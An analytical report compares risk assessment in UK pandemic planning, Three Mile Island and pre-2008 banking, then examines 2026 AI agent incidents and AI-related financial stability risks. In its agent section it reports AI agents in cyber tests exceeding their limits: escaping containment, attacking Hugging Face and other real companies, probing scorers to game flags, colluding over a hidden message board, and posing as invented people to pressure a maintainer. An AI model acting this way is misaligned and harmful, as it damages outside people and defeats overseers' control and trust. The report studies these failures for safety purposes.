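Progress on interacting risks is harder to judge because much of the work is classified. Hallett saw no reference to them in the 2022 assessment and no evidence of progress by December 2023. The UK Government replied that the Cabinet Office had added an analysis of linked risks in 2023. By mid-2025, the UK Government (2025) had built a digital tool to analyse these links, though only Cabinet Office teams could use it. It had also begun developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. The Academy had advised in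 2021 against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because assessors can't estimate it with much confidence for every risk.

Ministers rejected some of the structural changes Hallett recommended. She wanted to abolish the system in which one lead department prepares for each whole-system emergency. The government kept it, but the Cabinet Office now leads jointly with the department. She also asked for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, which she called the most important of her ten recommendations (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Instead, the Cabinet Office is setting up panels of outside experts to scrutinise its plans, and it ran a pilot in December 2025.

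### Three Mile Island

American regulators in the 1970s judged a reactor's safety largely by whether it could survive a fixed set of accidents. They paid most attention to a sudden break in one of the largest cooling-water pipes. Such a break leaves operators no time to think, so engineers designed emergency pumps to start automatically. Regulators and companies spent much less effort on small leaks, which develop slowly enough for operators to intervene and possibly make things worse.

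On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. One instrument suggested that the cooling system held too much water when it was losing water through the valve, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

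President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. The Kemeny Commission found that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it put much of the blame on their training and procedures and on a confusing control room. It also described a preoccupation with large breaks, and an attitude that anyone who could control those need not worry about smaller accidents.

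The Kemeny Commission's findings support the view that small, slow accidents received too little attention, though earlier work had studied them. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, estimated that a large pipe break would happen about once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a break of two inches or less about once in 1,000. It found that small breaks contributed more than large ones to the risk of a core meltdown, and that human error also contributed substantially. The Commission noted that American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years in total, and that, on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected within that time.

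In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged his colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

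As in Britain, part of the failure was a badly chosen scenario, and regulators might have prevented the accident if they had trained operators for a small leak. But a leak through a stuck valve is not dangerous if the emergency pumps keep running. This one became dangerous because it coincided with a misleading light and training that taught operators to fear too much water. An analyst who studied the valve, the light and the training separately could reasonably have called each one minor.

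Regulators responded by requiring better control rooms and more training, and the industry founded an institute to share lessons from incidents at different plants. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had required operators to work out which accident they were facing before they could respond. The new procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as water close to boiling in the reactor, and keep the core cool whatever the cause. This protects a plant even against combinations of faults that no analyst has thought of.

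### Banks before 2008

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank held enough capital to absorb its own losses. They paid much less attention to losses that many banks would suffer together, or to the harm a bank might do to others by protecting itself.

Mortgage losses were one such shared exposure. Banks and investors had bought securities that lost money only if an unusually large share of a pool of mortgages defaulted. Suppose a security loses money if more than 20 out of 100 mortgages default in a year, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, this will happen about once in 48 million years. Now suppose house prices fall nationwide in one year out of 20, and each mortgage's chance of default is 24% in those years and 4% in the others. The average is still 5%, but the security now loses money about once in 25 years. Rating agencies allowed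 for some correlation between mortgages, but far too little.

When a bank sells assets after a loss, it can spread the loss to other banks. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and must hold capital equal to at least 5% of its assets. If it loses 2, its remaining capital of 3 is enough for assets of only 60. Unless it can raise new capital, it must sell 38 of its remaining 98 in assets. A supervisor who looked at that bank alone would approve, because the sale makes it safer. But if many banks sell the same securities at once, prices fall, and each bank suffers a further loss that forces it to sell more.

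American house prices began to fall in 2006, and losses spread through banks that had bought mortgage securities or lent to others that held them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks nearly stopped lending to each other, and governments in the United States and Europe rescued financial institutions.

The official inquiries did not entirely agree on what caused the financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed, among other things, widespread failures of regulation. Only six of its ten members endorsed this conclusion. Three of the others gave more weight to a credit bubble that had also affected Europe, and the fourth blamed American housing policy. Inquiries agreed more widely about supervision. In early 2009 a group under Jacques de Larosière, advising the European Commission, and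 a review by Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's financial regulator, both criticised supervisors for concentrating on individual firms and neglecting the financial system as a whole.

The idea of supervising the financial system as a whole, or macroprudential supervision, predates the crisis. Bank supervisors in Basel used the term as early as 1979, and in 2000 Andrew Crockett, head of the Bank for International Settlements, argued for combining it with the supervision of individual banks. After the crisis, governments created bodies to do this, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States, the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. International rules now let regulators require banks to hold extra capital when lending is booming, and they require more capital from banks whose failure would hurt many others. Supervisors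 also run stress tests on many banks at once, and some have begun to examine the risks of banks' use of AI.

Of the three cases, banking most clearly supports assessing risks together. Testing each bank against a more severe mortgage scenario would have led supervisors to demand more capital, which would have helped. But it would not have revealed the effect of banks selling at the same time, because that effect could not be found in any one bank's accounts.

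### What these failures can show about AI

These three cases are well known because they went badly. If nearly everyone in a field assesses one scenario at a time, nearly every disaster in that field will follow such an assessment, even if the method does no harm. Judging the method requires knowing how often it was good enough.

The Cabinet Office names eight crises that required a response across government between July 2025 and June 2026, which make a less biased sample, though a very small one. At least two spread from one system to another, by its account. January's storms caused widespread utility failures, and conflict in the Middle East raised energy costs and with them the price of other goods. The Cabinet Office describes no comparable spread for most of the others, which include a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. Its descriptions are too short to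 rule out such spread, but they suggest that interactions are common in serious emergencies, though not universal.

Plans for a single scenario can also work, sometimes in an emergency the planners did not expect. Engineers had designed the containment building at Three Mile Island for a large pipe break, and it kept most of the radioactive material inside. British officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and in March 2020 they adapted it for the coronavirus within weeks. If planners had given up detailed work on severe scenarios to study interactions, they might not have had the containment building or the draft legislation.

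People conducting an inquiry already know the outcome, so hindsight makes the missed links look more obvious to them than they were. In an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended judged that ending more foreseeable than those who were not, and they were largely unaware that knowing the result had influenced them.

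The best protection against this is to look for warnings from before the event, and all three cases have them, though some were more useful than others. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer named the valve, the mistake and the remedy. Vallance made a general point about method, and the passage Hallett quotes mentions neither a pandemic nor a lockdown. An official who acted on his letter at once would have had a whole register of links to examine and no particular reason to start with pandemics or lockdowns. There is also no count of equally general warnings that came to nothing.

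Hallett rejects the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, since the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS had already caused serious outbreaks, and one expert witness said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. But she accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on that scale. She also warns that a false alarm can cost more than the outbreak it was meant to prevent, and that repeated false alarms make people distrust the next warning.

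The analogy with AI is weakest when it comes to historical records. Hallett's report lists eleven major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, with estimates of how many people each one killed, and economists have studied banking crises going back centuries. AI assessors have no comparable record, and they can't infer from reactor accidents or banking crises which AI risks are linked, or how strongly.

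British planners had good records and two recent coronavirus outbreaks to learn from, but they still planned for a large outbreak only of influenza. Some remedies work without predicting which failures will combine. Reactor operators who respond to symptoms, and banks that hold more capital than their own expected losses require, are safer against links that nobody has identified. Because assessors know so little about the links between AI risks, such remedies may be easier to justify than an elaborate map of how each risk affects every other.

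## AI agent incidents of 2026 that crossed risk categories

AI now has some failure records of its own, so far mostly about AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In 2026 several organisations tested how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, and during the tests some agents attacked real companies and people. The testers had set out to measure one risk, cyber capability, but they also found agents getting round their controls, cooperating without permission and trying to deceive strangers.

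### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI ran these tasks in July 2026 in an environment it believed it had sealed off from the internet. It had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the most its models could do. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI states in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

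OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had turned a shared software repository into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Some wrote in their chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it acts) that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers".

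The behaviour had begun on 12 May, when an agent that could not reach a file during a training run left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the repository, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity put the repository out of service. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

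Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that the intruder was probably its own agents. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Capability, containment, communication and scoring

The attack took considerable skill, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws. Yet in its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, also from July, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest level of cyber risk. In testing, Sol had been unable to carry out an autonomous attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The test and the attack are not quite comparable, because only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model of similar scale,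 which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

Containment failed at a shared component, the repository that every agent needed to install software. It was the agents' gateway to the internet and also connected them to one another. When agents found ways to misuse it, they could communicate with each other and reach the internet. OpenAI has since concluded that its controls must be independent. The beta-factor model leads to the same conclusion about two filters built on one language model.

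Communication then let each agent start from what the others had found. Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 agents face three barriers and each has a 1 in 500 chance of getting past any one of them. If they all work alone, the chance that any agent clears all three is about 1 in 180,000. If they share what they find, one agent's success gets all of them past a barrier, and the chance of clearing all three is about 43%. The real advantage was probably smaller, because agents that run on the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, though they find it hard to say how much of the coordination was useful rather than distracting.

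The scoring gave the agents a reason to search. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model in OpenAI's tests had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so on average each came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Some of this difference would appear even if the tasks were possible but very hard, since an agent that has solved its task doesn't need help.

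The agents did not need to attack anyone to get full marks, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a second check on whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI was not running such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

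The incident was less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests in attributing it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", because the conditions it names (impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents) were not independent. Persistent agents began searching because their tasks were impossible, and the search led them to the repository where the other agents were. Training made this more likely, because OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded a model for solving a task by going out of bounds. OpenAI's later review found that such behaviour had increased over one of the training runs.

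### One testing company and several disclosures

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

Four of the six runs affected the same company, because its web address matched the name of a fictional target. Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

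All six runs involved the test environment of Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

OpenAI has described a very similar case, in which its models reached the internet during a test and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. Irregular informed OpenAI of this on 29 July. Meta disclosed a breach in August and, according to The Record, also attributed it to a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing.

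Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, maintains that every disclosure after Anthropic's refers to the same underlying issue, which arose in a single test scenario. This is plausible for the name clash, which sent models from more than one developer to the same real website. It does not cover everything Anthropic found, since Anthropic's three incidents happened in three different scenarios. Their common cause was broader than one badly chosen name: all three scenarios had an internet connection that neither company knew was open.

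It is less clear whether Google belongs in this group. Google disclosed a breach in September, after Irregular had published its account. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, but this doesn't establish where the breach began.

The three developers shared a contractor, and their disclosures largely reflect one faulty test set-up. They are therefore weaker evidence of a dangerous tendency in the models than three independent discoveries would be. Irregular adds that the real website's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken into it, so the incident reveals little about any particular model's ability.

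The models behaved differently once the evidence suggested that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal model, stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate incident on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. Across 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

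In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent trials, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet for others, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent.

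A far higher share of runs also went wrong at AISI (about 8%) than at Anthropic (6 in 141,006). Differences between the tests probably explain more of this gap than differences between the models, since Mythos 5 took part in both. AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

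### What the test set-ups had in common

Irregular had no part in the AISI runs or in the attack on Hugging Face. The table compares the three set-ups.

| | OpenAI's own tests | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Through flaws in shared software | Through a connection left open by mistake | AISI allowed it |
| What testers had told them | To use only the specified flaw | That they had no internet access | Nothing that ruled out contacting real people |
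| Models that the organisations have named or described | An internal OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal Anthropic model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| First sign of the breach | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Anthropic reviewed old test runs | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert |

No single contractor or configuration links all three columns, but the same models recur. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, which puts that model in every column. The organisations also tended to switch off safety filters to measure a model's full ability. This is a sensible way to measure cyber capability, but it removes a safeguard while the tester is encouraging the model to attack something.

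The disclosures came close together partly because one led to another. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and came to light in July only because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look. This cascade of discoveries reduced harm. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

### Pauses and investigations

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July and shut off internal access to its most capable models. These pauses protected outsiders, but developers learned less from the tests they rely on to decide which safeguards a new model needs.

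Within a week, organisations turned to METR, which evaluates AI models, for help investigating incidents in three unconnected test set-ups. METR agreed on 29 July to investigate the Hugging Face attack. By 4 August, Anthropic was discussing a review of a second incident with METR, and AISI had announced that it intended to work with METR on a review of a third. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It isn't clear whether the overlap delayed any of this work.

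The investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This resembles the experiments in which language models overrated answers from related models.

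### Whether a narrower assessment would have caught them

One better check, confirming before each test that the machines could not reach the internet, would have prevented the breaches in Irregular's tests. This did not require studying how one risk affects another. Anthropic lists the check among the measures that could have helped.

The Hugging Face attack is a less clear case. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, one better safeguard might have been enough to prevent it. But OpenAI's staff had already received an alert on 27 June, traced it to a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, and let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of the message board's significance even after the outage in July.

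OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and is writing a procedure to bring the different specialists together. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Here a developer is itself arguing for joint assessment, though of flaws within one computer system rather than risks across a society.

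Of these incidents, AISI's is the strongest case for assessing risks together. A check of the network would have found nothing wrong, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Its staff had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by AISI's own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. They also had not thought that models with alignment training (training to behave as intended) clearly needed to be told to leave real people alone. In effect, they measured cyber capability while assuming the model would behave normally. A separate test for deception might have raised doubts about that assumption, but someone would still have had to consider its result when deciding whether to allow internet access.

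### Few cases, and no wider collapse

None of these incidents became the kind of social cascade that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe. The Hugging Face attack spread from one company's systems to another's because agents used stolen credentials, not because one institution's failure caused another's. The incidents therefore provide evidence about how weaknesses combine inside a test, but almost none about whether AI harms could together overwhelm a government or an economy.

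They also come from unusual conditions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the instructions and software it uses in its public products. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own mistakes. OpenAI limited the scope of even the independent investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's response and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

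The known cases may well be an undercount. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Unauthorised attacks are also hard to spot in its logs, which are full of attacks that the testers requested.

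## What financial stability authorities report about AI

The agent incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI harms can spread through an economy. Central banks have more, because they have tracked which firms owe money to which, especially since the 2008 crisis. Finance is therefore the sector in which officials most openly assess AI risks as interacting. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists among the US central bank's tasks both keeping individual institutions sound and monitoring their effect on the whole financial system. Its chapter *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* covers how new shocks might interact with existing weaknesses.

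In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) judged that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time than they were in December 2025. These weaknesses include high share prices, heavily indebted governments and risky lending.

### The survey of 23 market participants

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks people who work in finance which risks worry them. In the survey for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, 87% of the 23 respondents named AI, up from 50% in the spring (Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026). A year earlier, 30% named it (PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*). The share who named cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43% between spring and autumn.

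These percentages represent 20 and 10 people. The respondents are contacts of the central bank, not a random sample, and they answered in September and October, after the attack on Hugging Face had been in the news for weeks. The survey counts how many people mention a risk, not how likely or how bad they think it is. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) reports that respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the most severe consequences. Yet fewer than half of them named either risk.

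The categories overlap too. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, lists the reasons people gave for naming AI: cyberattacks, complicated financing, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would bring down the whole stock market. Cyberattacks and a market fall also have their own entries in the survey, so treating the entries as separate risks would count some worries twice. In November 2025, by contrast, the new concern was mainly that a change of mood about AI could lower the prices of shares and other risky investments (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Respondents now connect AI with more kinds of financial trouble, though these are still only their opinions.

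In September 2026, the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a reinsurer, and the London School of Economics published a study of the links that companies report between risks in their filings. Companies have legal reasons to mention any risk that might later hurt their investors, so a rise in reported links need not mean that more links exist. The reinsurer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against large losses.

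### How much money depends on the AI boom

The Federal Reserve's November report also contains data on borrowing, which are firmer evidence than the survey. The table combines press accounts of these data, including 第一财经's Chinese summary, *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), with a forecast that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave in a speech on 16 November. Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

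| What the figure covers | Amount | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for data centres and other advanced computing in 2026, up to October | $680 billion | Schroeder |
| Publicly traded debt outstanding for advanced computing, October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion | 第一财经 |
| Debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI firms, forecast for the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion | Richter |
| Guarantees and contract commitments of seven large technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $2 trillion | Mint |
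| Leases that these companies have signed but that have not yet begun | Almost $1 trillion | Mint |
| Exposure of the largest US banking groups to technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities | Close to $1 trillion | Mint |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some items more than once. A bond that one of the seven firms sold this year to build a data centre belongs in each of the first three rows, and also in the last row if a bank bought it.

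The guarantees, contracts and leases are off-balance-sheet commitments, meaning promises to pay that a company does not yet have to record as debt. Barr puts them at more than $3 trillion, which is the most the companies could have to pay, not what they expect to lose. A dollar due in 15 years also counts the same as a dollar due today, which makes the total hard to compare with ordinary debt, as Barr acknowledges (Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*). A lease of $100 million a year for 15 years would add $1.5 billion to the total, although at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $970 million today.

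Some of the guarantees are likely to fall due when chip makers are least able to pay. Chip makers often promise lenders that the chips a small AI company buys on credit will keep a minimum resale value. Suppose a lender accepts chips that cost $100 million as security, and the chip maker guarantees that they will sell for at least $50 million in three years. If demand for AI falls and they sell for only $20 million, the chip maker owes $30 million. But the same fall in demand will also have reduced its sales of new chips and left it owing money on its other guarantees. An analyst who assessed each guarantee separately, assuming the chip maker's finances were normal, would underestimate the risk.

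Large technology companies and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and young cloud-computing firms, which use the money to buy chips or computing power from their investors. Critics call this circular financing. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker can report $10 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid for an AI service. The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make real demand hard to gauge.

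According to Schroeder, the Federal Reserve says these ties might let the largest firms absorb the losses of smaller ones and protect everyone else, or might leave the largest firms far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest. A large firm can probably rescue one failed customer, but it would struggle to rescue all its customers in a general fall in demand, which would also reduce its own income.

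### What the Bank of England added in July 2026

In April 2025 the Bank of England set out four ways AI could threaten financial stability. Banks and insurers might base important decisions on models with the same weaknesses, traders' models might buy or sell at the same time, many firms might depend on a few AI providers, and AI might help cyberattackers. All four risks arise from the financial system using AI or being attacked with it.

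The July 2026 report adds that the financial system finances AI. Investors lend money for data centres because they expect businesses to adopt AI, and businesses can adopt it only if someone builds the data centres. So disappointment about either can damage the other. Officials plan to monitor both and to include AI in their regular checks on banks and markets, but they leave AI's effects on jobs to later work.

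Bank of England staff tested what would happen if investors lost faith in AI's profitability. In their scenario, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. About half of that reduction comes from more expensive credit and just over a third from lower share prices. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, so they would have to lose about 90% of their value to cause a 45% fall on their own. The scenario therefore assumes that the losses spread to other companies.

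The result is fairly reassuring, because British banks have already passed stress tests at least as severe as this scenario. But the central bank still had to hold something steady when studying how risks interact. It assumed that government bond markets would keep working well, and officials accept that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure.

If AI falls short of expectations, it could create a need for government help while adding to the debt burden that limits such help. Heavily indebted governments have less room to spend in a crisis, and investors currently expect AI to raise growth enough to keep those debts affordable. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and otherwise balances its budget. If GDP also grows by 4% a year in cash terms, the debt ratio stays at 100%. If growth slows to 3%, the ratio rises by about one percentage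 point a year.

### From an investment reversal to a cyberattack

The events that authorities warn about separately can form a chain. Investors lose confidence in AI, lenders lose money, investment funds rush to sell, similar trading models sell too, and a cyberattack disables a provider that many firms share. The evidence for these steps varies widely.

A reversal in AI investment is conjecture, but there are good data on how much money would be at stake. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest builders of AI data centres to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, they expected over $1 trillion. The companies' spare cash is shrinking, so they increasingly depend on lenders. Barr reports that borrowing costs for weaker borrowers have risen significantly in recent months, and iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* mentions that some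 lenders have become reluctant and some companies have shelved bond sales. These are signs of caution rather than a reversal, and Barr allows that the boom may continue.

The largest US banks' exposure of roughly $1 trillion comes from data, but any estimate of their losses is conjecture. If they lost 5% of it, an invented rate, they would lose $50 billion. Much of the exposure is to highly rated technology companies and utilities, where losses might be very small. Barr is less worried about direct losses because debt still funds only a limited part of the boom and he regards the large banks' capital as protection.

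This link is getting stronger, however. At the end of 2025, AI companies accounted for 1% of outstanding US high-yield bonds, the kind that riskier companies sell. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for 41% of new issues that did not just replace old debt. A check on existing debt would therefore find a much smaller problem than a check on new debt.

Lenders can also lose money because AI succeeds. Early in 2026, new models led investors to doubt the future of many software companies. Software companies are among the main borrowers from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, outside the bond market. A fund that lends to both software companies and data-centre developers may be partly protected, because bad news about AI's abilities hurts the developers but helps the software companies. This protection would fail in a general panic, when lenders withdraw from all risky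 borrowers.

Of all the links in the chain, forced sales have the strongest evidence. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors, are borrowing significantly more to buy shares. If prices fall, these funds may have to sell, just as a bank with too little capital may have to sell after a loss.

A fund in this position may sell whatever it can sell fastest, such as government bonds, and so spread the disruption from AI shares to a market unrelated to AI. Something similar happened after the Middle East conflict began in February 2026, when hedge funds cut their borrowing and made British government bond prices move more sharply, although the market coped. The mechanism has therefore been observed, but it is still conjecture that a fall in AI shares would trigger it on a dangerous scale.

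There is much less evidence that similar trading models would react alike. Barr describes herd-like trading by AI models as a possibility (CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*), and the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4* (2026) lists it among the questions for an expert panel in May. Experiments have found that language models often make the same mistakes, but synchronised trading requires them to make the same trade at the same time with enough money to move prices. Traders can also move together without AI, since many already buy whatever is rising and sell whatever is falling. A fall in which everyone sells would therefore not prove that their models caused it.

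Barr also speculates that in a bank run, AI agents that manage customers' accounts could withdraw money from a troubled bank faster than its safeguards can handle, even if every agent does what its owner wants.

A cyberattack on a shared provider would worsen the effects of the earlier links, although falling share prices don't cause attacks. A payment outage that would be a nuisance in a calm week could cause a default by a fund that has to repay its lender that day. The Bank of England points out that international tension makes cyberattacks more likely and could upset markets at the same time, so an attack and a market fall could have a common cause.

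Its officials consider three possible futures for cyber risk.

| | How attack and defence develop | Where the main danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Firms and suppliers fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them | Constant repairs that sometimes cause outages, and reliance on a few AI providers for defence |
| Middle case | Large firms keep up, but some smaller suppliers do not | A failure or precautionary shutdown at one supplier disrupts several firms |
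| Worst case | Attackers quickly obtain more powerful models, and firms fall behind | Attackers exploit the same weakness at many firms, and suppliers cannot help all their clients at once |

These are conjectures about how often shared providers would fail, whereas the data concern what AI models can do. In one AISI test, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. The Bank of England cautions that the tests don't prove models can reliably break into well-protected firms, because no defenders were trying to stop the attack. The Bank finished its analysis on 26 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, though not a bank.

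In the Bank of England's survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents put a cyberattack among the five greatest risks to the British financial system, and 26% ranked it first. They answered before AI companies announced the most capable models that the report discusses.

The best case in the table also suggests how an AI investment reversal could weaken cyber defences. If banks come to rely on a handful of AI developers that depend on investors' money to find and fix flaws, a loss of investor confidence could interrupt the service that protects the banks. This possible link connects financing and cyber defence, which the Bank of England covers in separate chapters. It is speculative, but an assessor could begin by asking banks which AI developers they rely on and how long those developers could operate without new funding.

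### Where AI may reduce the risk

The evidence that AI helps defenders is better than the evidence for most of the chain. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used a model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Once a maintainer repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against any bank that runs the software.

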